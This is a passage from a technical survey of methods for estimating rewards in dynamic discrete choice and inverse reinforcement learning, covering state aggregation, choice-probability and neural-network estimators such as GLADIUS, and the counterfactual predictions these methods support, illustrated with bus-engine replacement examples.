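| Replacement cost and mileage | At random | 0.149 | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| Replacement cost and mileage | In order | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Replacement cost only | Never | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.198 |
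| Replacement cost only | At random | 0.171 | 0.193 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| Replacement cost only | In order | 0.170 | 0.096 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Mileage only | Never | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Mileage only | At random | 0.185 | 0.197 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Mileage only | In order | 0.174 | 0.236 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Neither (three scenarios) | All three ways | 0.199–0.200 | 0.199 | 0.198–0.199 | 0.198 |

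Ignoring the nuisance variables underestimates the cost of mileage by up to 39 per cent. Even when these variables affect only how fast mileage rises, the error is as large as 13 per cent. Their influence becomes part of the shocks, but the model assumes that the shocks are independent over time and unrelated to the next mileage.

In two scenarios, both with buses that changed group in a fixed order, two clusters gave a worse estimate than one. This may be partly because merging groups discards a bus's history. If a cluster contains two consecutive groups, a bus that has just entered it is unlikely to leave soon, while one that has been there longer is more likely to, but the merged model gives both the same chance of leaving. Whatever the reason, an analyst can't assume that a few clusters are better than one.

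Using six clusters did no harm, which suggests that allowing too many is safer than allowing too few. But with 40,000 observations, each of the six clusters still had plenty of data, and allowing too many would be riskier with a smaller dataset. The test also suited the method, because a tree can reproduce the boundaries of the true groups exactly, and the researchers set the maximum number of clusters close to the true number.

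### The weight on transitions

The weight λ determines how much the transitions count. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan first rescale F_trans so that it equals F_choice before any cuts. They then multiply it by a relative weight, so a relative weight of 2 makes a 1 per cent improvement in F_trans count twice as much as a 1 per cent improvement in F_choice.

A second set of simulations had 30 nuisance variables, of which ten mattered, and 15 true groups. The researchers tried seven relative weights from 0 to 100 and scored the clusters on held-out data. With 100 buses over 100 periods, the best weight was 100 when the groups changed in a partly predictable order and affected mileage, and 0 when they changed at random and did not affect mileage. The researchers conclude that the analyst should use the data to choose the weight.

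The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because changing the weight also changes the score. The score measures only how well the clusters predict choices when the weight is 0, and almost entirely how well they predict transitions when it is 100. If a set of clusters improves the transition part by 20 per cent and the choice part by 5 per cent, a higher weight will give it a better score even though the clusters haven't changed. The procedure therefore tends to favour whichever part is easier to improve. This may not give the best reward estimates, and Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan report no parameter errors for these simulations.

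### Summaries of the state from economic theory

A shopper who is thinking about buying a camera can buy now or wait for a better offer. With ten cameras and ten possible prices for each, there are ten billion combinations of prices. *Fast and simple inner-loop algorithms of static / dynamic BLP estimations* (2024) calls it unrealistic to specify fully how product characteristics change, especially with tens of products. Many studies replace them all with one number, as Hendel and Nevo did in 2006 for goods that people store and Gowrisankaran and Rysman did in 2012 for durable goods. The number is the inclusive value:

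ω = log Σ_k exp(u_k)

Here u_k is the value of camera k to the shopper today, minus the disutility of its price. The formula for ω is the same log-sum-exp as in the soft Bellman equation, so ω is the average value of the best camera once the shopper has seen the shocks.

With Gumbel shocks, the value of buying today depends on the cameras only through ω, so the summary loses no information about that value. The strong assumption, called inclusive-value sufficiency, is that the probabilities of next month's ω depend on today's market only through today's ω.

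This could fail when two shops have the same inclusive value today but different price trends. Suppose one shop sells a single camera worth 1.69 and another sells two cameras worth 1 each, so both have an inclusive value of 1.69. The first shop's price is stable, but the second's prices are falling, so each of its cameras will be worth 0.5 more next month. Next month is the last chance to buy, not buying then is worth 0, and γ = 0.9. Waiting is worth 0.9 × log(exp 1.69 + 1) = 1.68 at the first shop and 0.9 × log(exp 2.19 + 1) = 2.07 at the second. The shopper therefore buys today with a probability of 50 per cent at the first shop and 41 per cent at the second. A model that merges the two shops with equal weights predicts 46 per cent at both.

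Derdenger and Kumar (2019) show in *Estimating dynamic discrete choice models with aggregate data* that the resulting estimates are biased and inconsistent. In their simulations of people adopting a durable good, the method did better when consumers were less patient or more sensitive to price. Impatience probably helps because the error is in the value of waiting, which matters less to an impatient consumer. The method underestimated how strongly a product's sales respond to its own price in the long run, and overestimated how much profits change with prices. Having more products did not reliably help. With eight products, the parameter estimates were more biased than with five, and in some cases than with two.

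But these results do not settle whether the assumption is wrong for real shoppers. Unlike in the merged bus problem, the real agent here may be the less informed one, since few people forecast the price of every camera separately. If shoppers judge the market by one overall impression and forecast from that, merging causes no error. Derdenger and Kumar therefore urge researchers to find evidence for what they assume about consumers' beliefs. An analyst can check whether anything besides ω helps predict next month's ω, but this tests how the market behaves, not what shoppers believe about it.

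Inclusive values also change during estimation, because u_k depends on θ. For each candidate θ, Derdenger and Kumar's program recomputes ω in every period, fits a straight line to predict the next ω from the current one, and solves the planning problem on a grid of 30 values. Two markets can therefore share a grid point under one θ and not under another. SAmQ and the decision tree instead fix the clusters before the search for θ begins.

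### Grouping people or actions instead of states

Clustering can also address a different problem, which is that individuals may differ in ways the data don't record. Rust, for example, suspected lasting differences of this kind between buses. Merging recorded states cannot capture them. *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2022) instead uses K-means to group individuals with similar averages over their records, such as how often each chose an action, and then estimates the model with parameters that can differ between groups.

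This adds computation, because the analyst has to solve a separate planning problem for each group with its own parameters. It also requires long records. Rust's buses averaged 78 months of data, and most would have had about one engine replacement or none, so replacement frequencies alone could not sort them reliably. An older approach estimates the hidden types and the reward parameters together. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan note that its usual algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best, and becomes impractical with many hidden states. Their tree uses only recorded variables, so it can reduce the problem of hidden differences only as far as those variables account for them.

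*Data-Driven Resource Aggregation for Scalable Digital Twin and Simulation Model Generation* (2026) combines inverse reinforcement learning with K-means to group machines. The method infers a reward from records of which machine a dispatcher chose in each state, then groups machines whose advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), are similar across states. The machines are the dispatcher's actions, so this reduces the number of actions and leaves the states unchanged. In the soft model, the advantage equals log π(a | s), so the inferred reward affects the grouping only through the fitted model's probability of choosing each machine in each state.

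Geng and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, SAmQ was the first state aggregation method for inverse reinforcement learning. Whether it was depends on whether work in economics counts, since Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan's paper, whose first version dates from 2022, addresses the same estimation problem under the name economists use.

### Which states each method merges

The pairs of states in the table below come from earlier examples. The table assumes exact action values for SAmQ and, for the decision tree, an endless record, a positive λ and no limit on the number of clusters. The variable that distinguishes the two states in each pair is in q.

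| Pair of states | How they differ | SAmQ | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Rewards and next states differ but offset each other | Merges | Separates |
| Night and airport trips | The rewards are equal but depend on different parameters | Merges | Merges |
| Two depots | One charges rent on arrival | Separates | Separates |
| Red and blue buses | Nothing that affects choices | Merges | Separates |

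SAmQ can merge states that have the same behaviour but different rewards, as it does with X and Y. The tree avoids this because it groups states by where actions lead as well as by choices. If λ were zero, it would group them by choices alone and would merge all four pairs, including the depots, where merging distorts the predicted choices.

Merging the two kinds of trip does the most damage to reward estimates, because it leaves only θ₁ + θ₂ identified. Nothing leads the tree to separate them, since their acceptance rates are equal and the driver's choices don't affect which kind comes next. The analyst can prevent the merger by putting the kind of trip in x, because the tree can't merge states that differ in x. In general, every variable in the reward formula belongs in x. The same precaution would work for SAmQ if the analyst allowed it to merge only states with the same value of x, although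 this would leave more states.

Inclusive-value sufficiency is less exposed to this problem than its crude summary suggests, because the model still predicts which camera a buyer picks, with probability exp(u_k) / exp(ω), and those choices reveal how shoppers trade off price against quality. The decision to buy or wait may not reveal this, since a cheap, poor camera and an expensive, good one can have the same inclusive value. Merging markets with the same inclusive value affects only the forecast of future markets.

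When the clusters are only approximately right, SAmQ has a bound, even if a loose one, that connects the error in Q to the error in θ. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan give no such bound for an imperfect discretisation. The error does not always shrink with each cut, as in the two scenarios where two clusters did worse than one, so re-estimating θ as the tree grows is a more useful check than the score F alone.

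## Estimating rewards in large state spaces without merging states

Merging states shrinks the planning problem in the inner loop. An analyst can instead keep every state and avoid solving the problem for each θ by using estimated choice probabilities, observed transitions, simulated paths or a flexible function such as a neural network.

### Choice probabilities in place of the inner loop

The nested method needs an inner loop because the agent's future behaviour depends on θ. But the record already shows that behaviour. In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed estimating the choice probabilities π̂ from the data first and then holding them fixed. For rewards that are linear in θ, each action value is then the weighted sum of parameters from the section on identification:

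Q(s, a; θ) = Σ_k θ_k X_k(s, a) + E(s, a)

X_k(s, a) is the expected discounted amount of feature k, and E(s, a) is the remainder from the shocks. If x_k is the amount of the feature this month, Rawat and Rust show that X_k solves

X_k(s, a) = x_k(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_b π̂(b | s′) X_k(s′, b)

For K parameters, this means solving K + 1 linear systems once, before the search for θ begins. Estimating θ is then an ordinary logit regression with the X_k as regressors.

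The method is surprisingly robust to errors in π̂. Suppose the toy record is endless, with equally many months at each mileage, but the analyst computes the regressors as if the agent tossed a fair coin every month. The logit still gives θ₁ = 0.93 and R = 1.86, compared with true values of 1 and 2. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed repeating the procedure, using the fitted model's choice probabilities to compute new regressors. In the toy problem, the second round gives 1.00 and 2.00. If the rounds converge, they produce the same estimates as the nested method, usually with fewer policy-iteration steps.

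This works because the true policy maximises the agent's value. A small departure from it therefore lowers the value only in proportion to the square of the departure, and noise in π̂ stops mattering in large samples. Rawat and Rust say the one-round estimator is less precise than the nested method. But with linear rewards, their formula for the one-round estimator gives the same action values as the first round of Aguirregabiria and Mira's method, so any loss of precision should occur only in small samples.

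That can still be a serious loss. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn of heavy bias in small samples, where choice probabilities and transitions are estimated imprecisely. The linear systems also have one unknown for each state or state-action pair. An analyst has to solve them only once, but still needs a choice probability for every state, and real records are often too short to estimate them all.

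### Regressors from observed transitions

Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid both the large linear systems and the transition law. They approximate each regressor by a weighted sum of basis functions, φ(s, a)ᵀω, where φ might contain mileage, its square and an indicator for replacement. The method chooses ω using temporal-difference learning, which compares the prediction for one month with that month's feature plus γ times the prediction for the next month in the record. The weights make the average difference, multiplied by each basis function, equal to zero:

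ω = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φx]

Here φ′ is the value of the basis functions at the next recorded state and action. With 20 basis functions, this is a system of 20 equations, even if there are a million states. Each recorded next state is a draw from the transition law, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate that law.

With one basis function per state-action pair, the method reproduces the standard choice-probability estimator exactly. With one per cluster-action pair, each weight is the cluster's average feature plus γ times the average of the next weights, so clusters are one possible choice of basis functions. A poor choice, whether of clusters or other basis functions, leaves a bias that more data won't remove.

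*Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, by Khwaja and Srivastava, raises the related objection that the error of temporal-difference learning can exceed the best possible approximation error by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The bound for merged states contains the same factor.

Avoiding a transition model also discards information when a good model is available. According to Rawat and Rust, Adusumilli and Eckardt acknowledge in the published version of their paper that the nested method is more efficient if the transition law has a known formula with few parameters. As that formula becomes more complex, the advantage shifts to temporal-difference estimation. For rewards nonlinear in θ, Adusumilli and Eckardt propose a version of temporal-difference estimation that can use any prediction method, including neural networks, but takes more computation.

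### Cheaper simulation

Khwaja and Srivastava keep the transition law and start from forward simulation, an older method that simulates many paths from each state and action and averages their discounted rewards. The paths have to be long when the agent is patient. With γ = 0.99, a 100-month path leaves out 37 per cent of the total discounted weight.

Ordinary forward simulation uses each path only to value its starting point. Khwaja and Srivastava also update the value of every state and action along the path. Their preferred version simulates one or a few steps and then adds the current value estimate for the state reached, so short paths can still account for the distant future.

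In their simulations, this method produced parameter estimates up to three or four orders of magnitude more accurate than ordinary forward simulation, while using paths up to ten times shorter. With about 5.77 million states, it was 6 to 14 times faster. But it still needs as much real data to estimate the choice probabilities and transitions it simulates from.

### Approximate values with a penalty

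Constrained optimisation treats the value of every state as an unknown and requires the soft Bellman equation to hold exactly. Luo and Sang's SEES method (2024), which Rawat and Rust summarise, replaces the separate values with a flexible function that has parameters φ, and the exact constraint with a penalty. It maximises

log-likelihood(θ, φ) − λ · BE(θ, φ)

where BE is the average squared gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The function must become more flexible as the sample grows, or an approximation error remains.

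A small gap does not guarantee accurate values. Adding a constant C to the true value of every state creates a gap of (1 − γ)C. With Rust's discount factor of 0.9999, values that are all 100 too high satisfy the equation to within 0.01. Such a shift doesn't affect choices. Nguyen's neural-network estimator (2025) compares the gap in each state with the gap in a reference state, so a shift common to all states cancels.

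Standard errors are harder to calculate because the best φ changes with θ, and working out how requires a matrix of second derivatives that is usually too large to compute for a neural network. Nguyen uses equilibrium propagation to find the effect of θ without that matrix.

### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain go further and drop the formula for the reward. Their method, GLADIUS, which they present in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, trains one neural network for Q and another, ζ, for the expected value of the next state. It needs an anchor action with a known reward. For each observation, the objective is

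−log π_Q(a | s) + 1[a is the anchor] × { [r(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]² − γ²[V(s′) − ζ(s, a)]² }

where π_Q and V are the softmax and log-sum-exp of Q. Training adjusts Q to lower the average of this expression and ζ to raise it.

The first term fits the choices, which determine only the differences between action values. The first square sets the level of these values by comparing the anchor's value with its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The last square corrects a bias that arises when transitions are random. Suppose the anchor earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, and γ = 0.5. The correct Q is 0.5, but each recorded transition gives a target of either 0 or 1, so the first square averages 0.25 even when Q is correct. Without a correction, training could lower this average by bringing the estimated values of the two next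 states too close together. The best ζ is the average next value, 1, so the last term subtracts 0.25.

After training, the reward for any action is Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

The paper proves that training finds the global optimum under certain conditions, even though the objective is not convex. The main step is to show that the squared slope is always at least proportional to the height above the minimum, so the objective has no flat points above its minimum. The average error in Q shrinks at a rate of 1/√N with the number of observations and, at best, T^(−1/4) with the number of training steps. Halving the error from limited training can therefore take 16 times as many steps.

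One condition is that the network can adjust its outputs independently at all the sampled states, which requires at least as many weights as distinct state-action pairs. The paper shows that very wide networks satisfy this condition, but its experiments used two hidden layers of ten units each. In the experiments with many state variables, this gives at most about 1,200 weights for more than 100,000 distinct pairs. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover those experiments, although GLADIUS performed well in them.

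### A direct comparison with SAmQ

One of the GLADIUS experiments compares it directly with SAmQ. The simulated buses have 20 mileage levels, a running cost of 1 per level, a replacement cost of 5 and a discount factor of 0.95, and the researcher observes each bus for 100 periods. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated rewards, with standard errors in brackets. The nested method was given the true transition law and the correct reward formula.

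| Buses | Nested method | GLADIUS | SAmQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 (1.70) | 3.44 (1.28) | 4.92 (1.20) |
| 250 | 1.37 (0.77) | 0.84 (0.51) | 3.65 (1.00) |
| 500 | 0.90 (0.56) | 0.55 (0.20) | 3.13 (0.86) |
| 1,000 | 0.71 (0.49) | 0.52 (0.22) | 1.55 (0.46) |
| 2,500 | 0.68 (0.22) | 0.13 (0.06) | Out of memory |
| 5,000 | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.12 (0.06) | Out of memory |

GLADIUS clearly outperforms SAmQ with 250 buses or more. With 50 buses, the difference is about as large as the standard errors. The memory failures came from the code that Geng and colleagues released, and better code might avoid them.

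Two methods that fit behaviour without enforcing the soft Bellman equation had errors of 46 to 119 per cent, so the Bellman term matters for accuracy.

Surprisingly, GLADIUS also beat the nested method, even though the nested method had the right formula. The paper attributes this to the error measure, which gives most weight to common states. About 70 per cent of the months in which the agent kept the engine were at mileage 1. In the run shown in the paper, GLADIUS had almost no error there but was off by 6 per cent at mileage 10, while the nested method was off by about 1 per cent everywhere. GLADIUS also receives the anchor's reward as an input, so if the anchor was replacement, it was given a cost that the nested method had to estimate.

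The researchers then added variables that affected neither rewards nor mileage, using 1,000 buses. With two such variables, the errors were 1.24 per cent for GLADIUS and 1.79 per cent for SAmQ. With five, they were 2.51 and 2.77 per cent, a difference well within the standard errors. The error of GLADIUS rose to 6 per cent with 20 variables and 11 per cent with 100, but the paper reports no SAmQ results for 20 or more. As in the decision-tree simulations, these variables took new random values every period, so the researchers did not test persistent ones.

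The simulations also have far more replacements than Rust's data. The paper's frequencies imply that the agent replaced the engine in about four periods out of ten, compared with at most about one month in 80 for Rust's 1975 buses. If replacement were the anchor, those buses would provide around 50 observations to fix the level of the action values.

### Confidence intervals after flexible estimation

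The error in a neural network's estimates usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, and ordinary standard errors don't account for the resulting bias. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate this bias and remove it. Their method estimates a single number, such as the value of a policy, that depends smoothly on the choice probabilities and transition law.

The simplest case is estimating log π(replace) at mileage 1 in the toy problem, where the true probability is 42.3 per cent. If a network estimates the probability as 40 per cent, its estimate of the log is log 0.40 = −0.916. The correction is the share of replacements in separate data divided by the network's estimated probability, minus one, which is about 0.056 in a large sample. Adding it to the log estimate gives −0.860, compared with the true value of −0.861. In general, the correction also has a second part for errors in the transitions.

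The remaining error depends on squares and products of the first-stage errors. In typical cases, confidence intervals are therefore valid if the first-stage errors shrink faster than N^(−1/4), a much weaker requirement than shrinking at the rate 1/√N. The theory also assumes that the discount factor is known and that every action has a probability safely above zero in every state, which is a strong assumption when replacements are rare.

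The target can also be a coefficient such as the replacement cost. van der Laan and colleagues define it as the coefficient in the straight-line formula that best approximates the reward, once a normalisation such as an anchor has fixed that reward. The coefficient therefore has a clear meaning even if the true reward is not a straight line. Standard errors from a merged model do not account for the error that merging introduces, and in the two-cluster bus model the interval for R missed the true value.

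### Two hundred million road segments

In the largest application, Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023) inferred travellers' preferences on a road network with 200 million states (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*). Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. Their largest reward model has 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for every connection in the network.

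The improvement was 16 per cent for driving worldwide and 24 per cent for mopeds and scooters in nine test cities. For driving, the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the traveller's rose from 42.8 per cent with a hand-tuned baseline to 49.6 per cent, so the 16 per cent is a relative gain.

Barnes and colleagues did merge some states. If a road segment had only one exit, they joined it to the next segment and added their features together. This loses nothing when the reward is linear, because the traveller had no choice to make there, but it introduces some error when the reward is a neural network. They also split junctions with many exits into several smaller ones, which saves memory and loses nothing. All their main results use both steps, which together cut the number of nodes in a test region from 124,402 to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect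 on accuracy.

Most of the scale came from training separate models for different regions in parallel, from the simplicity of road networks, and from a shorter inner loop. Transitions in a road network are simple because a turn always leads to the same road. To shorten the inner loop, the planner applies the soft recursion for only ten steps and then assumes that the traveller takes the best remaining route. This gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than the full recursion.

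The parameters are hard to interpret as preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model assigned the gated segment a large positive reward to offset the error. This correction is useful for recommending routes, but it is not evidence that people prefer roads with gates.

### Clusters or flexible functions

The table compares the methods, assuming that any reward formula they use is correct.

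| Method | Needs a transition law | Needs a reward formula | Bias with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged states | Between clusters | Yes | Yes, unless the clusters are exact |
| Choice probabilities | Yes | Yes | None |
| Temporal differences | No | Yes | Depends on the basis functions |
| Simulation with reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | None with enough simulation |
| Penalised approximation | Yes | Yes | None if flexibility grows with the data |
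| GLADIUS | No | No, but needs an anchor | None if the networks can represent the values |

The strongest argument against merging states is that the resulting bias remains however much data the analyst collects, unless the number of clusters also grows. One counterargument is that flexible methods need a lot of data before avoiding this bias makes them more accurate. Rawat and Rust warn that when data are sparse, model-free estimates of Q can be poor and the resulting rewards unreliable. A biased but stable estimate from merged states may then be closer to the truth.

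The evidence for that reply is weak. In the toy problem, the two-cluster model beat the full model only when records were very short, and SAmQ did not beat GLADIUS even with 50 buses. Merging might help when actions are rare or agents are very patient, but the direct comparison did not cover those cases.

Interpretability isn't a reason to merge states either. The replacement cost is easy to interpret because the analyst assumed a simple formula for the reward, and the choice-probability and temporal-difference methods can use the same formula without merging any states.

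### Starting from a merged model

The two approaches also work well together. The choice-probability method tolerates errors in π̂, so an analyst who has too little data to estimate π̂ in every state can take it from a model with merged states, then use the original states to compute the regressors and fit the logit.

In the two-cluster model of the toy problem, the chance of replacement is 30 per cent at both low mileages and 77 per cent at both high ones. Starting from these probabilities, one round of the logit on all four mileages gives θ₁ = 1.00 and R = 1.99, compared with 0.92 and 1.55 from the two-cluster model. The two-cluster model was too crude to estimate the costs directly, but it described behaviour well enough to compute the regressors.

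The extra round can also restore identification. Merging night and airport trips left only θ₁ + θ₂ identified, but the merged model still predicted the correct acceptance rates. A logit on the original features recovers each parameter separately.

This test is favourable because the record is endless and the transition law is known. With a million states, the regressors would have to come from simulation or temporal differences, and errors in these would affect the estimates. In the temporal-difference version, the analyst could use both cluster indicators and mileage as basis functions, so that two engines in the same cluster could have different values.

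## Using the recovered reward in a changed environment

As Rawat and Rust note, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models of what people want predict the effects of a new policy better than summaries of past behaviour do. Such predictions depend on having the right reward. Even when the analyst keeps every state, several rewards can fit the same choices perfectly but imply different behaviour when the environment changes.

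### Same fit, different predictions

Suppose the supplier in the toy bus problem stops selling new engines and offers only reconditioned ones, which start at mileage 1. The replacement cost is still 2. The table shows how often Zurcher would replace an engine after this change under each of three rewards from an earlier section, all of which fit his current behaviour perfectly.

| Mileage | Current behaviour | True reward | Log π as the reward | Keeping set to zero |
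|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 42.3% | 33.2% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 60.9% | 68.9% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 80.9% | 85.8% | 89.6% |

Zurcher would replace engines less often at every mileage, because a reconditioned engine is worth less than a new one. An analyst who used log π as the reward would predict no change, because every state then has value zero whatever the transition law, and the agent's behaviour stays the same. With the last reward, the analyst would wrongly predict more frequent replacement. Its shaping term is based on replacement leading to mileage 0, so it now overstates the reward for replacing an engine by 0.875, and the agent behaves as if an engine cost 1.125 instead of 2.

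### Predictions that do not depend on the choice of reward

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) call these predictions identified counterfactuals and work out which counterfactuals qualify.

Any of the three rewards can be used to analyse a subsidy of 0.5 per replacement. The subsidy adds 0.5 to the reward for replacement in all three, so they still differ only by shaping and imply the same behaviour. They also agree when an action is removed, provided the transitions for the remaining actions don't change. For example, all three give the same prediction for a ban on replacing engines at mileage 0. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the choices also determine how much the agent would gain or lose from such a restriction.

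A percentage change in the replacement cost has different effects under the two rewards. A 25 per cent rise adds 0.5 to the true cost. Under the reward that assigns zero to keeping the engine, it adds 0.28 to the cost at mileage 0 and 0.78 to the supposed profit at mileage 3. Rust used his model to predict how the demand for engines would respond to their cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the observed choices do not determine this prediction if the replacement cost can vary with mileage and rises by a percentage. Rust's prediction therefore depends on his assumption that the cost is the same at every mileage.

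Their simulation of a firm entering and leaving a market shows how large the disagreement can be. The firm pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost while active, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. An analyst has to assume one of these amounts, and often sets the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The table gives results for a firm outside the market when demand is at its middle level.

| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
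|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry now | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| With a 10 per cent subsidy | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |

The two subsidies are identical in the true model. In the model with no scrap value, the estimated entry cost is negative, so the percentage subsidy becomes a tax.

The recovered reward is generally unreliable for predicting the response to a change in the transition law. However, if a variable evolves independently of the agent's choices and affects the reward through a formula that the data can determine, the analyst can predict the response to a change in how it evolves. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues changed the way demand fluctuates in the entry simulation, all three models produced the same result. The reconditioned engines do not fall under this exception, because they change what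 follows one of Zurcher's own actions.

A correct formula for the whole reward would solve the problem, since only θ₁ = 1 and R = 2 fit the toy data. But a wrong formula can also fit well. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this with American farmland, using resale prices as extra evidence of each field's value. Based on these prices, they rejected the usual assumption that leaving land out of crops has no switching cost. Models with and without that assumption predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, but opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting.

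### Evidence from more than one environment

If two agents share a reward but face different environments, their choices can determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough to predict behaviour in any environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that predicting behaviour in one particular new environment requires less. It is possible if and only if observing a third agent in that environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

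For example, data from the earlier section's two bus fleets, which have different route lengths, cannot show whether the reward includes a payment for replacements and an offsetting charge for new engines. This doesn't matter for predicting choices in a third fleet with a different route length, because the payment and the charge still cancel. But if managers installed reconditioned engines instead of new ones, they would receive the payment without the charge, so data from the two fleets would not be enough to predict their choices.

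Some ambiguity in the reward cannot be removed, but it is harmless. For example, an agent cannot influence the weather, so a bonus for sunny days never affects its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes a variable agents cannot influence, observing more agents will never fully determine the reward. In their simulated grid with changing wind, they still predicted the best policy for an unseen wind pattern after observing four agents.

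These conditions assume that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. The agent earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In one environment its actions have no effect on the next state, and in another they have almost none. The two environments formally satisfy the condition for recovering the reward, yet a reward with the opposite sign fits both sets of choices almost perfectly. In a third environment the agent can choose to stay in the good state. Solving the example shows that an agent with the true reward would leave that state 34 per cent of the time, and one with the recovered reward 64 per cent of the time.

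Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are by taking, for each one, the set of reward changes that leave behaviour the same, and computing the angle between the two sets. When the angle is small, a slight error in the choices allows a large error in the reward. Their bound on the loss in a new environment is inversely proportional to the squared sine of half this angle. They also prove that a reward learned from a single agent works approximately in environments close to the original.

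The guarantees are too weak to use directly. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, one factor in the two-agent bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. But the experiments follow the pattern the guarantees describe, since the recovered rewards transferred better when the two agents had faced more clearly different winds.

### Averages that go out of date

Merging states adds a problem that remains even if θ is exactly right. Geng and colleagues' cluster averages reflect the states the agent used to visit, and a change in policy or environment can change which states it visits.

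In a long record of the toy bus, 45 per cent of the months in the low cluster are at mileage 1 and the rest are at mileage 0, so the average running cost in that cluster is 0.45θ₁. If the city pays a subsidy of 1 per replacement, Zurcher replaces engines sooner and the share at mileage 1 falls to 40 per cent. The average cost falls to 0.40θ₁, although the cost at each mileage does not change. The chance that an engine in the low cluster moves to the high cluster if it is kept also falls from 45 to 40 per cent.

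Reconditioned engines have a much larger effect. Once the remaining new engines have aged, every bus in the low cluster is at mileage 1, so the cluster's average cost rises to θ₁ and keeping an engine always leads to the high cluster. An analyst who reused the old cluster model would miss the change, because replacement still leads to the low cluster.

The Lucas argument applies to the model's cluster averages because they summarise Zurcher's past behaviour, though the reward parameters may describe what he wants.

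### Reusing the clusters or returning to the original states

An analyst who has estimated θ from merged states can drop the clusters, put θ back into the original reward formula, apply the new transition law to the original states, and solve that problem. This takes far less computation than estimating θ on the full state space, because the analyst solves the large problem only once for each environment.

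The next table compares the two approaches by the long-run share of months in which Zurcher replaces an engine. It uses the two-cluster estimates from a long record, θ₁ = 0.92 and R = 1.54.

| Model | Now | Subsidy of 1 | Reconditioned engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 40.4% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Estimated θ, original states | 43.8% | 55.7% | 54.4% |
| Old cluster model | 42.3% | 57.5% | 42.3% |

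With reconditioned engines, Zurcher is less likely to replace an engine at any given mileage, but he makes more replacements overall because the buses spend more time at high mileages.

Returning to the original states predicts the change from the present fairly accurately. It predicts a rise of 11.9 percentage points for the subsidy (the true rise is 10.2) and 10.6 for reconditioned engines (the true rise is 9.9). The old cluster model predicts a rise of 15.2 points for the subsidy and no change for reconditioned engines.

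The levels are less accurate. Even if the environment doesn't change, the estimated θ predicts too many replacements in the original states. This is because the estimator lowered R to compensate for the merged model undervaluing new engines, and the model with the original states doesn't undervalue them. The extra round of estimation described in the previous section would correct most of this error.

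If the full problem is too large to solve even once, the analyst could keep the clusters but update the averages. The analyst would simulate the new policy in the original states, recompute the weights, solve the cluster model again, and repeat until the weights stop changing. The simulation still requires the new transition law for the original states.

Neither approach helps when merging has left θ unidentified. In the example of night and airport trips, the data determined only that θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. Suppose airport trips rise from half of all trips to 80 per cent. The driver would still accept 73 per cent of trips, since the true value of both parameters is 1. Using a cluster model with updated weights, an analyst who had chosen θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0 would predict 60 per cent, and one who had chosen θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = −3 would predict 20 per cent.

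The clusters can also become invalid when the environment changes, because SAmQ merges states that had similar action values in the old environment. For example, if buses differ in their exhaust emissions but operators pay nothing for emissions, SAmQ can correctly ignore the difference. A new emissions charge would make the difference matter. An exact bisimulation has the same weakness, but it remains valid under any change that affects all the states in a cluster in the same way.

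### When the decision-maker groups the states

So far the agent has known the exact mileage. Suppose instead that Zurcher looks only at a gauge with a green zone for mileages 0 and 1 and a red zone for 2 and 3. The merged model might then describe him better than the full one.

Economists call this kind of behaviour "rational inattention". *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) uses a version in which the agent never sees the state directly. The agent chooses how precise a signal to receive, and more precise signals may take more effort to get. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is given the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

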